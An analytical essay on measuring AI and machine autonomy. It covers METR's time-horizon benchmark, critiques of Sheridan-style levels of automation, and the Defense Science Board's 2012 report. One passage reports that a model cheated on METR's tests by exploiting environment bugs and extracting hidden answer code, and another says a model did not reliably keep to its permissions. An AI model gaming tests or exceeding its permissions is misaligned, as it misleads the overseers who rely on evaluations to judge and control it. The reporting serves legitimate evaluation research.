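A well-known measurement of what AI models can do gives each model a single number, which seems to leave out differences between tasks and situations. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which the nonprofit METR updates as it tests new models, reports each model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that the model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and times them, then runs the model six times on each task. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

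METR says its time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI agent can act autonomously. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, because they are self-contained and a computer can usually check the result. The human times come from people as new to the problem as a recent hire would be, so an experienced employee might need much less time.

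Even for software, the length of a task is only a rough guide to whether a model can do it. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, the model succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the rest. The horizon also depends on the required reliability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Anyone who wants to leave a model alone with a job therefore has to say how often it may fail.

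The choice of tasks also affects the estimated horizon. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of existing models. The estimates changed mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs, while new testing software accounted for a relatively small share of the change. This is mixed evidence on the third myth. METR can't test a model on its own, because it has to combine the model with a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages its steps. But if changing the surrounding software makes little difference, much of the ability comes from the model itself.

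Permission enters the measurement as well, as METR found with another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026 METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends heavily on how METR scores such attempts:

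| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Far outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. OpenAI's lawyers had to approve the post, although METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result. The first row estimates what the model does within the rules, and the last is closer to what it can bring about if nobody enforces them. They differ by a factor of more than 20, and further testing could not tell METR which row is the model's "real" autonomy, because they correspond to the two questions that Bradshaw and colleagues want to keep separate.

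METR published newer results in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new tests also included work that depends on judgment. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR asked models to design evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model that can work through a week-long programming task may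 thus be unable to decide what is worth testing, as a researcher must.

Data from inside companies support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart, and forecasts built on it, with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the tasks models can handle in this messier work are far shorter than the chart suggests. His title goes too far, since METR never claimed that its clean tasks represented all work, but his objection is fair against forecasters who extend the chart to predict when AI will do a researcher's job.

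*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) supports critics of single scales, arguing that nobody has a good scale for AI capability. Unlike a degree on a thermometer, which always means the same amount of extra heat, an extra point on a benchmark has no fixed meaning, so a jump in the score may reflect the test more than the model.

Still, METR found similar exponential growth, from different starting points, when it measured other kinds of work. Something general about the models seems to be improving, and a single number can track it reasonably well, even if it doesn't show employers which jobs a model can do unsupervised. METR's number is best understood as shorthand for how a model performs on particular tasks, in a particular situation, at a required success rate.

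### Fluency, fragility and salt

If a machine could cope with very many situations, we might be able to call it autonomous without listing them. We call a person fluent in French without listing the conversations she can hold, and we don't withdraw the word because she gets lost in a lecture on patent law. *AI, Robots, and Swarms* (Ilachinski 2017), a study of military robots and AI, defines an autonomous system partly by its breadth, since it must respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before deployment. It also describes autonomy as a range of "context-dependent capabilities" of people and machines together, so Ilachinski evidently sees no conflict between breadth and dependence on context.

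This is a good objection, and whether it succeeds depends on evidence about the machine. The word "autonomous" needs no qualification when success in some situations is a reliable sign of success in the others the listener has in mind. A driving examiner watches a candidate for less than an hour on a few roads and licenses her for all of them, because people who can manage those roads can mostly manage the rest. Current AI models don't support that inference. Their time horizons differ enormously between kinds of work, and even among programming tasks of the same length they may always succeed at one and always fail at another. If these differences shrink, it will become reasonable to call a model autonomous without qualification, at least in the sense of self-sufficiency.

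Defining autonomy as the ability to generate one's own goals, as Luck does, is another way to avoid specifying a task and situation. This definition has the same problem of scale as the Urban Challenge example. A coding agent told to fix a fault may decide for itself to write a test, search the records and rewrite a function. It generates those goals but not the goal of fixing the fault, so whether it is autonomous by this definition depends on which goals we consider.

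Another objection accepts that autonomy is relational but denies that this makes it special, since fragility and solubility are relational too. A glass breaks on a stone floor but survives a fall onto a cushion, and table salt dissolves in water but hardly at all in cooking oil. We still regard fragility and solubility as properties of the glass and the salt, because their structure explains what happens to them. Similarly, a thermostat's design explains why it works in a living room but fails in Antarctica, and an engineer could make it work in both places by changing only the thermostat.

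The objection is right about self-sufficiency. Johnson and colleagues say that autonomy is not a "mere function of the machine", but solubility also depends on more than the substance, and chemists can use the word because they have agreed on standard conditions. "Soluble" normally means soluble in water unless someone names another solvent, and chemists can look up how many grams dissolve at a given temperature. Autonomy has no such default, though METR's collection of tasks is an attempt to create one for software work. In a field with an accepted test, "autonomous" could become as harmless as "soluble". People would still have to name the task and the situation, as the critics demand, but they could do it once for the whole field instead of in every sentence.

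The comparison with solubility fails for self-directedness, so the relational claim holds in full there. Whether salt dissolves depends on the salt and the water, but whether a rover may choose its own route depends on NASA, which can give permission in the morning and withdraw it in the afternoon without changing the rover. Permission is like a driving licence in that somebody has to grant it for some purpose and can take it back, so no standard conditions can make it a property of the machine.

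GPT-6.1 Astra complicates this only a little. How reliably a model keeps to its permissions is a property of the model, which engineers can test under stated conditions as they test its ability to write code. OpenAI could have given Astra narrower permissions, but that alone would have been a weak safeguard, because the tests had shown that the model did not reliably keep to its permissions.

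## The objections to ranking autonomy in levels, and the replies

A single ladder of autonomy looks doubtful if a machine's ability and its freedom can differ and both change with the task. Bradshaw and colleagues think this is almost enough to refute their second myth, the belief that levels of autonomy give a sound scientific basis for planning the development of autonomous systems. But they find the belief so widespread that they list seven objections to it. Six come from the 2011 article in which Johnson and colleagues criticised the ten-level scale, and the seventh, that levels are not human-centred, is new. Most engineers know the scale only in its short form, which omits much of the 1978 original, so some objections may apply to the abridgement and not to the idea of levels.

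### What the short list left out

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 table took up three pages. Its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", which for an air traffic controller might be one change of heading for one aircraft. For each level the table had a description, a column for what the human does and a column for what the computer does, with arrows connecting the two. Johnson and colleagues reprint level 6, adding a reporting step from level 8 so that one example contains all the elements:

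| What the human does | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| Requests options | Gets the options |
| Requests that the computer select an action | Selects an action |
| Approves the action | Starts the action |
| Requests a report | Reports what it did |

In the list that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, this level takes one line, in which the computer gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. In the form that Johnson and colleagues print, all ten lines begin with the computer, and the human's requests and the arrows are gone. The 1978 wording had the computer inform the human "in plenty of time to stop it", so a designer had to leave the person long enough to react. The 2000 wording instead limits the time the person has.

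Sheridan helped write both versions, so the short list is not an outsider's misreading. In 1978 he and Verplank also warned that more capable computers would increase the demands on some human functions and the need for good interaction between people and computers. Sheridan later said that people had taken the published levels more seriously than their authors expected.

Restoring the missing columns would still not satisfy the critics, because even in the 1978 table only the human can request options and only the computer can report. No row has the computer asking the controller whether a runway has reopened, or the controller telling the computer that a pilot has a medical emergency.

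### One ladder for different kinds of work

Bradshaw and colleagues object that people who use levels treat very different kinds of work as equivalent. Getting options, selecting one and starting the action are task work, which even someone working alone has to do. Requesting, approving and reporting are teamwork, which is needed only because two parties are involved. Task work itself mixes reasoning, deciding and acting.

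Suppose a hospital has a machine that dispenses medicines. If its designers move it from level 4 to level 5, it still suggests a dose but now also dispenses it once the pharmacist approves. If they move it from level 7 to level 8, it dispenses exactly as before but stops telling her about each dose unless she asks. Both changes are one step up the scale, even though the first gives the machine a new job and the second takes away the pharmacist's best chance of noticing a mistake.

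This objection is weaker than it looks, because a ranking doesn't need equal steps. A runner who finishes second may be a second or a minute behind the winner. The objection does count against anyone who treats the numbers as amounts, for example by averaging the levels of a system's parts or counting each new level as a year's progress. The 2000 model also answers part of it by giving each of its four stages of work a separate level. Johnson and colleagues reply that the four stages only underline how much the functions differ, and still leave out how they depend on one another. They have a point, because a designer can't learn from a separate level for analysis that a controller can choose only among the options the analysis has left on her screen.

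### Two designs that nobody can rank

A scale of levels has to rank designs, and the critics argue that the ten levels don't do so consistently. Johnson and colleagues ask whether a machine that gets options has a lower level of autonomy than one that selects an option, if the first machine filters the options and the person has no other way of finding out what they are.

Take a computer that has found 20 safe headings for an aircraft, and two designs for presenting them to the controller:

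| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Headings she can choose | Three that the computer has picked | All 20, with the computer's suggestion at the top |
| Who sends the instruction to the aircraft | The controller | The computer, once she approves |
| Level on the short list | 3 | 5 |

B is two levels above A on the list, and in B the computer does carry out one more step. But in A the computer has ruled out 17 headings that the controller never sees. If the only heading that also avoids a storm is among them, she can't use it. The computer has more control over the decision in A and does more of the execution in B. Ranking the two designs overall would require weighing control over the decision against execution, and the scale provides no way to do that.

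Separate levels for choosing and acting solve only half of this problem. They correctly rank B higher on acting, but they also rank it higher on choosing, because suggesting one option ranks above narrowing the options to a few, and the list of levels does not cover whether the controller can still see the other options.

A designer can still rank the two designs by a single stated criterion. A is more automated if the criterion is how many safe headings the controller can choose from, since it leaves her three and B leaves her 20. Ranking them by who sends the instruction makes B more automated. The objection therefore shows that the ten levels don't form one consistent order, but it doesn't show that every ordering of designs is arbitrary.

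Airlines ran into the same difficulty in practice. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a 2013 report on flight-path automation for the Federal Aviation Administration. According to the report, several airlines at first had policies that ranked cockpit automation in a strict hierarchy of levels. With experience, they concluded that no such hierarchy exists, because pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently and in different combinations. They then rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suits the situation.

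The hierarchy failed because it had no place for most combinations of the aircraft's features. Four features that are either on or off give 16 combinations. One combination is clearly more automated than another only if it has all the same features on and at least one more. A ranking built on that rule, from everything off to everything on, can include at most five combinations, which leaves out at least 11. Ranking each feature separately avoids the problem, but then the aircraft has no overall level.

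### Context, and several things at once

The third objection is that a level means little without the task, the goals and the surroundings. According to Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, carmakers began with situations such as a car ahead braking hard at high speed. A car that illegally crosses a junction in front of the driver is a harder case. An automated car at a given level on the usual scale may handle the first situation and fail at the second.

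Kaber adds that drivers who leave minor hazards to the car get less practice, and may then be worse at handling the serious hazards that the car still leaves to them. He expects problems if drivers' skill at handling moderate hazards declines faster than engineers can automate that task. The risk at a given level would then rise over time even if nobody altered the car.

Sheridan concedes much of this. Canellas and Haga (2020) quote a 2018 article in which he cites the American road-safety agency's categories for automated cars as a key example of levels that don't suit their context. Johnson and colleagues, although they are critics, partly defend the 1978 table by pointing out that its title limits it to a single decision. Level 10 therefore meant only that the computer handles that one step entirely alone. Later researchers extended the idea to complex systems with many people and machines.

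This history limits the objection. A driver who hears "this is a level 2 car" learns little about which hazards the car can handle. A statement such as "on this motorway, in dry weather, the car sets the speed and the driver may override it" is clear and useful, but it is so specific that it hardly needs a level number.

Bradshaw and colleagues also believe that levels encourage oversimplified thinking, for example by presenting work as a sequence when much of it happens at once. An air traffic controller with a level 6 system might have ten seconds to veto each new heading. If three proposals arrive together, she has about three seconds for each, while still talking to pilots. Each decision is still at level 6, but she is much less likely to veto a bad one.

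This objection applies to the 1978 table at least as much as to the short list, because the arrows make the work look like a sequence. Johnson and colleagues notice that level 6 requires the computer to warn the human in time to stop it, which implies that the human is watching while the computer acts. Yet "stop" does not appear among the functions, which is a real gap in the table. The wider claim about how levels affect designers' thinking is less secure, since neither article compares designers who use levels with designers who don't.

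Kaber reports Naikar's related 2018 criticism that levels record who does what at present, but not who else could do it. If an autopilot disconnects, the crew's safety depends on whether a pilot can take over at that moment. Endsley, who defends levels, allows the level of each function to shift as needs change. That permits handovers, but somebody still has to find out who can take over each time.

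### Teamwork and the needs of the user

A level of automation divides duties between a person and a machine. Bradshaw and colleagues object that many of the hardest design problems are about teamwork, in which each party also supports the other's performance. Jamieson and Skraaning give an example from their work on highly automated nuclear power plants. They had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that coordinates the rest, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. Research on levels gave them no useful guidance on either question.

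The objection seems to conflict with the complaint that levels mix teamwork with task work, since a scale that mixes them must include some teamwork. Both can hold if the point is that the scale includes only a few simple exchanges, such as approving and reporting. That makes the scale incomplete, which justifies adding to it but not yet abandoning it.

According to Kaber, Endsley accepted in her 2018 commentary that levels are useful but called for a model that covers more of what designers have to decide. Her own model, Human-Autonomy System Oversight, includes interface design and treats the level as one variable among several. Jamieson and Skraaning go further and think that research on levels has closed off design questions too early. But they warn that focusing only on teamwork or trust could narrow the choices in the same way.

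The sixth objection is that levels are not human-centred. A 2007 survey of research on people and robots had called them perhaps the most strongly human-centred use of the concept of autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues reply that if this were true, engineers would not have to add separate requirements for machines to be usable, useful, understandable and observable. Two conflict-resolution systems at the same level, for example, can differ greatly in how clearly they show the controller what they are doing.

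This objection is fair, but it is the weakest of the seven. Levels can serve people by recording how much choice they keep, while other requirements cover what they can see and understand. In the same way, a rule on door width is there for people in wheelchairs, even though the building also needs rules about lighting.

### What a designer can do with a level

The last objection matters most in practice. Johnson and colleagues say that levels work as labels but don't help a designer choose between them, so designers can only build one version, try it, then build another and compare the results. Suppose a hospital is deciding whether its dispensing machine should wait for approval or act unless someone vetoes it. The scale gives each design a number but doesn't predict how many wrong doses each will let through.

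Defenders have tried to supply such predictions. Wickens and others combine the stages and levels into a single "degree of automation", which rises as the machine does more of the work and as it works at later stages, such as action instead of analysis. According to a NASA presentation, a higher degree brings greater benefits when the automation works correctly and greater problems when it fails. A designer who expects frequent failures would therefore choose a lower degree. According to the same presentation, designers can reduce the problems by making the automation transparent, so the degree alone does not determine the outcome.

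In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found support for the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning object that only four of the 18 used participants other than students, and that most were laboratory studies with artificial tasks. They took those four studies, added one of their own with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator, and correlated each outcome with the degree of automation. A correlation of 1 means that the two rose together in perfect order, and 0 means no relationship.

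| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in normal operation | 5 | −0.82, 0, 0, 0 and 1 |
| Performance after people took back control | 1 | 0 |
| Operators' awareness of the situation | 4 | 0, 0, 0 and 1 |

These results give a designer of a power station or cockpit very little to rely on, but they do not refute the trade-off. The method ranks outcomes by whether the differences were statistically significant, so a small study can produce a zero even when a real effect exists. The model's most important prediction is about what happens when automation fails, and only one of the five studies measured how well people performed after taking back control.

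Researchers have since turned to arguing about what counts as a failure. In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson published a set of failure mechanisms to consider when designing experiments. It drew fifteen commentaries, and Skraaning and Jamieson's rejoinder lists points on which they and the commentators still disagree. Until researchers agree on how to simulate a failure, they will struggle to agree on whether higher degrees of automation make failures worse.

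According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber wanted to keep levels as a basis for prediction because they are handy and because researchers should not discard the best aid they can offer designers until they have a replacement. He wanted finer levels, with a detailed account of how people respond to each one. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail would help, and they don't accept that critics must have a replacement ready. They cite Price's 1985 warning that function allocation relied on large amounts of data about human performance that did not exist and probably never would. They also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling at which a software architect asked whether anybody found levels useful, and nobody said yes. The workshop is slight evidence, though its participants did have an actual system to build.

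Canellas and Haga quote Sheridan as saying that levels were never "a prescription for designing automation". In his 2018 commentary, which EE World quotes, he doubts that anyone can make a science of dividing functions between people and machines, and he expects the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. Sheridan therefore largely agrees with the objection about guidance. It applies to Kaber's programme, which promises predictions, but not to Sheridan's position.

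### What the defenders keep

The best defence of levels assigns them to parts of a machine's work rather than to the whole machine. Endsley assigns a level to each function, and the 2000 model assigns one to each stage. This largely answers the objection about order and fits the 1978 title, but it makes levels less simple. With ten levels at each of four stages, a single function has 10,000 possible profiles, and most pairs of profiles have no clear order. Jamieson and Skraaning expect the theory to end up describing each situation separately, without general predictions that a designer could use.

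Levels may still be worth having as a shared vocabulary, and Kaber points to the scale for cars adopted by the engineering society SAE. But a review cited in A2I2's *Automation framework* (2018), from an applied AI institute at Deakin University in Australia, found wide variation in how authors define and refer to levels. Kaber himself thinks that level 3 for cars should involve the driver more than SAE's definition does. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* reports that drivers are often unsure what their cars can do, and proposes telling them only whether they are "driving" or "riding". That is still a scale, with two levels, and it withstands most of the seven objections because it tells the person what to do.

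Researchers also need some way to vary automation in an experiment. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, compared several levels in a simulated control task because earlier work had assigned each task entirely to either the person or the machine. Endsley's later "automation conundrum" holds that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and be able to take over. Testing that claim requires a way to decide which of two designs has more automation.

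Christopher Miller took a position between the two sides in 2018. The abstract of his commentary, which appears on ScienceGate's *continuous analog* page, describes the relationship between people and automation as a continuous space with many dimensions. Dividing that space into levels means treating everything within a level as the same. As a counterexample, Miller gives an e-mail filter that might delete one message without telling the user, move another to a junk folder where she can find it, and put a warning on a third. A single level for the filter would misdescribe at least two of these actions, and Miller argues that even separate levels for the stages of its components leave out important details.

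Miller accepts that categories are useful when they remove confusing detail and leave the relationships that explain what happens. Doctors can divide cancers into stages, for instance, because they know which differences affect a patient's chances. Miller thinks too little is known about people and automation to choose the categories well, so researchers need better models before they can draw up good levels. Kaber wants the same models but hopes to reach them by refining the levels.

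Miller is right that a useful scale depends on knowing which differences matter. But researchers can't collect that evidence without provisionally sorting designs, and they can revise the categories as they learn more, as doctors did with their stages. Levels are easier to defend as experimental conditions, which researchers can redraw after each study, than as milestones in a ten-year plan.

Designers also still have to answer the question that levels were meant to answer, such as whether the dispensing machine waits for the pharmacist. Mary Cummings argued in the same special issue that levels are of no use in design beyond classifying systems, but she also proposed a method that Kaber recommends for deciding between partial and full automation. In a 2019 talk, Kaber assigned the rival methods to different phases of a project. Designers would use levels at the start to identify feasible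 ways of dividing the work, then use coactive design, the critics' own method, for the detailed design, the prototypes and the system in use. The question is still open in nuclear power, where Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role*, go back to the history of function allocation to ask how much automation new plants should have.

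## The Defense Science Board's 2012 recommendation to drop levels

In 2012 the argument over levels reached the US Department of Defense (DoD), which was spending money on them. Two years earlier, the under secretary responsible for buying weapons had asked the Defense Science Board, the department's independent advisers, to set up a task force on autonomy. The board's resulting report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), prompted Bradshaw and colleagues to write about the seven myths.

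### A request for more autonomy

In a March 2010 memo, the under secretary anticipated "unprecedented, perhaps unimagined, degrees of autonomy" in military systems. The task force had to look for missed opportunities, explain what was holding the armed services back, and assess how autonomy could reduce the number of people stationed near the fighting. The under secretary also wanted a roadmap for exploiting autonomy on the battlefield as quickly as possible.

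The task force concluded that the services were using too little autonomy. Software could already handle a drone's takeoff and landing, follow waypoints, plan a route and bring the drone home after it lost its radio link, but the services used it inconsistently. Small drones often needed two soldiers, one to fly and one to watch the video. The task force thought that existing software would let one soldier look after several of them part-time. It also found that the word "autonomy" made some military leaders imagine computers acting out of control, which put them off machines that didn't behave that way. The Federation of American Scientists titled its notice about the report *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*. The task force rejected levels because it thought they led to worse autonomous machines.

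### What the task force held against levels

Section 3.2 of the report is titled "Defining Levels of Autonomy is Not Useful". The task force objected to the wasteful debate over definitions and to the many studies of levels that the department had paid for. It found these studies "counter-productive" because they directed attention to the computer instead of to its collaboration with the operator. A team that plans its work around the functions a machine needs for the next level has little reason to work on the displays that show an operator what the machine is doing. According to the task force, this produces brittle machines, and the services then need more people to make up for what the machines can't do.

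Assigning one level to a whole vehicle also implies that the vehicle stays at that level for a whole mission. But a drone may work under three different arrangements at once, holding its own course while it waits for a person to approve a new search area and leaving an analyst to decide whether the truck in the picture is a target.

The task force traced much of the trouble to a misreading of Sheridan. It understood his levels as a way to describe how a person and a machine are sharing work at a given time, but the services had turned popular versions of the scale into development plans in which each level was a milestone harder than the last.

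The strongest part of the case is that the levels are not ordered by difficulty. An automatic door opens without human approval, which puts it at the top of the ten-level scale. A program that suggests one good treatment for a patient is only at level 4 but is far harder to build. An engineer who treats higher levels as progress may therefore spend years removing the person from a task when the difficult and useful work is giving that person better options.

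Section 3.2 gives little evidence for its argument against levels. It names no programme that levels damaged and gives no figure for the money wasted. It also doesn't compare machines designed using levels with machines designed without them, so the claim that levels cause brittle designs rests on the members' judgment.

The Defense Science Board worded its advice in three ways. In section 3.5, it formally recommended that the department "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy" and develop a reference framework. In the executive summary, it advised the department in one place to abandon "the debate over definitions of levels of autonomy" and in another to abandon the use of levels altogether. These instructions differ because a department can stop defining levels and still talk about them, and the Pentagon later did something close to this.

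### Three views of a design

The task force offered a candidate replacement for the department to refine. Designers would use it to examine a proposed system from three perspectives.

The cognitive echelon view describes automation by whose work the machine does. A drone pilot controls one vehicle and its sensors, a section leader plans a mission for several vehicles, and a mission commander assesses the whole situation. The task force found that the services had mostly automated the pilot's work. Staff still did much of the work of matching dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets by hand, although software is good at that kind of problem.

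The mission timeline view divides a mission into beginning, middle and end, because people and machines may share the work differently in each. The services had concentrated on the middle, for example by letting a drone follow a planned route. They had done less to help operators plan before take-off or revise a plan when the weather or the target changed.

The trade-space view lists five balances that more autonomy can upset:

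| Name | What the designer has to balance | Signs of imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The best performance on expected missions against the ability to cope with surprises | Sudden breakdowns; higher training and staff costs than promised |
| Plans | Following a plan efficiently against checking thoroughly that it still fits | The system carries on with a plan that events have overtaken |
| Impact | Central control against control spread over many units | Expensive coordination; commanders who micromanage |
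| Perspectives | A close view of one place against a wide view of the area | Too much data and slow decisions |
| Responsibility | Short-term goals against long-term ones | Units pass risk and blame to one another |

Suppose a design team wants a drone to land itself. Under the echelon view, automatic landing relieves the pilot but doesn't help the commander. Under the timeline view, it affects only the end of the mission. Considering the fitness balance would lead the team to ask, as a level number would not, what happens on a damaged runway, which the software may not recognise, and who will still know how to land by hand.

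The framework doesn't settle these questions either. It gives the department no way to choose between a design that copes better with surprises and one that needs fewer staff, and its five balances have no units. The task force recognized this and called for a formal measure of brittleness. In their June briefing, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, co-chairs Murphy and Shields (2012) also asked for new ways to quantify design trade-offs and the cost of coordination. The definitions were inconsistent too, since one list in the report accidentally swaps the meanings of "impact" and "perspectives". The framework is best understood as a checklist for reviewing a design, which is a modest improvement on a scale that engineers were using as a plan.

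### The Predator figures

In the executive summary, the Board promises a detailed example from the Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft that is used to watch an area for long periods and can carry missiles. The figures are spread across three of the five balances in Section 3.3.3.

In its discussion of fitness, the task force describes how demand for drones outgrew the plans. Planners had expected reconnaissance missions with 20 orbits, meaning places over which the Air Force keeps a drone on patrol, but commanders came to want 85, around the clock. The task force reports that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single orbit. At that rate, 20 orbits would take 3,400 people and 85 would take 14,450. The task force's explanation is that a new capability encourages decision makers to work close to its limits, which is very like Woods's law of stretched systems.

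Under perspectives, the task force reports that the Predator's growing volume of data required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. The 5% figure is hard to interpret because most of the video may contain nothing a soldier needs. Under responsibility, the task force writes that 30% of the cost of operating the Predator "could be reduced" if the aircraft took off and landed by itself. This might mean a saving of 30% or a smaller saving on 30% of the costs.

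The section presents its examples as cases where added autonomy had unintended consequences, but the Predator is a poor example. People flew it by remote control and analysts watched its pictures, so much of the staff was there because the system had so little autonomy. The figure for take-off and landing clearly supports adding more. Elsewhere in the report, the task force says the services rushed prototypes designed for remote control into war, with little thought about which functions a computer might take over. The report also gives no staffing figure for crewed aircraft on the same patrols, so readers can't tell whether 170 people is a lot.

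The figures do support the narrower point that a planner could not have used a description of what the aircraft can do to work out how many people the Air Force would need. That number depended on how many patrols commanders asked for, how much video each patrol produced, and who had to look at it.

### A continuum, an allocation and a promise of savings

The report keeps some of the ideas it criticizes. It describes autonomy as "a continuum from complete human control of all decisions" to a state in which the computer has many functions and a person supervises. A continuum answers the complaint that levels are discrete, but it still treats autonomy as a single quantity, which Bradshaw and colleagues would call their first myth a year later. The passage can also be read more generously as giving each function its own continuum, since it says that a person may keep some functions while the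 computer handles others. On that reading, the task force is close to Endsley and to the 2000 model, both of which use levels. The chapter on testing even discusses what testers must do "as the level of autonomy increases".

The framework's first purpose is to make designers explicitly allocate cognitive functions and responsibilities between the person and the computer. This is function allocation, which Dekker and Woods had said ten years earlier could not make progress on coordination. The task force improved it by letting the allocation change during a mission and by listing the burden of coordination among the things that can go wrong. But neither the three views nor the five balances directly address whether an operator can see what the machine is doing, anticipate its next move and redirect it, so a programme manager could complete the framework and still approve a machine that its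 operator cannot understand or predict. The task force did want displays that show what a machine is doing and why, but it listed them among the gaps in research, in a different part of the report.

The report at first appears to contradict itself on staffing. The task force wrote that the true value of unmanned systems is "not to provide a direct human replacement", and it warned the department about the substitution myth by name. Yet it also expected autonomy to have "a dramatic impact" on staffing. Software would let one operator manage several large drones, monitor the aircraft so that fewer mechanics could maintain them, and help with the analysis that occupied about a third of the staff supporting Air Force drones.

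The two positions are compatible, since someone who rejects the substitution myth can still expect a saving after counting the new work. But the task force didn't count it. One soldier is supposed to run several small drones part-time. If there are four drones, each raising 15 alerts an hour that take a minute to check, the alerts fill the whole hour and leave no time to plan flights or change batteries. Whether the job is part-time depends on how often the software raises alerts, and the report gives no figure for that. Murphy and Shields were more cautious in their briefing, warning that coordinating joint activity "may require more people or investment".

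### How independent the task force was

The report's language is familiar partly because David Woods was one of the task force's 12 members. Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University and one of the two co-chairs, had written an article with him in 2009 on laws for responsible robotics, which the report cites. Woods is an author of 20 of the roughly 100 entries in the bibliography. The list also includes the 2004 article on ten challenges, two 2011 articles by Johnson and colleagues, and a 2011 article by Hoffman and Woods on "five fundamental trade-offs", which is probably the source of the framework's five balances.

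When Bradshaw, Hoffman, Johnson and Woods quote the Board in support of their views, they are therefore partly quoting themselves. The report is not independent confirmation of the theory of joint activity.

The recommendation still carries some weight. The other members included three retired generals and admirals, artificial intelligence researchers, and people from Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems, none of whom had an obvious stake in the theory. They heard two dozen briefings from the armed services, research agencies and manufacturers. The report is fairly good evidence that the services were using levels as development plans, because the members had seen the plans. It also shows that the argument could persuade people who build and command these machines.

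### What the Pentagon did with the advice

The department adopted the three-part framework more readily than it stopped using the word "levels." In March 2015 Jon Bornstein, who led the Pentagon's working group on autonomy research, presented the group's plans at an industry conference. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) began with the 2012 report and highlighted its advice to embrace the framework, buy software separately from vehicles, and develop new ways of testing, but omitted its advice to abandon levels.

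The working group, however, organized its research by technical area rather than by level. Its four areas included machine perception and the interaction between people and machines, and each had near-term and long-term aims. Some of the aims, such as common ground and the ability to understand a teammate's actions, could have come from Klein and colleagues. The group still used phrases such as "different levels of authority, control, and collaboration", and it wanted people and machines to adjust the level during a mission. The task force would have had little reason to object, since its own framework lets the division of work change from one phase to the next. The passages about full autonomy are more awkward. The group stated on one slide that neither the warfighter nor the machine is truly autonomous, but on a later one it looked forward to testing "a fully autonomous system". It listed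 staff savings first among its reasons for doing the research.

The Board returned to the subject in a second study, *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). It wrote that no machine and no person is truly autonomous in the strict sense, citing the article on the seven myths, and said it would therefore sometimes speak of autonomous capabilities instead of autonomous systems. A table of what machines might soon be able to do lists observability and directability as likely in the near term and mutual predictability as possible in the long term. The joint-activity critics had asked for all three properties.

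The Board's 2016 study also narrowed the definition of autonomy. In 2012, any capability that people delegated to a machine counted as autonomous. In 2016, a machine that followed fixed rules was automated, not autonomous. To be autonomous, it had to compose courses of action and choose among them using its own understanding of the situation. A drone that lands by a fixed procedure is autonomous under the 2012 definition but not under the 2016 one. The new distinction is itself a two-level scale, and it added to the debate over definitions that the 2012 task force had considered wasteful.

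The Air Force went furthest in accepting the 2012 argument. *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019), a book-length study led by a former Air Force chief scientist, repeats the recommendation for its own reasons, which are that levels designers could use had proved hard to define and that people adapt to automation in unexpected ways. It reviews definitions of autonomy from 2012, 2013 and 2016 but doesn't offer a formal one. Instead, it describes how an officer would like to deal with an autonomous system, by telling it what to do, what not to do and perhaps why, without having to explain how. This is close to Bradshaw and colleagues' distinction between freedom and ability, since "what not to do" sets the machine's permissions and "how" is left to its competence.

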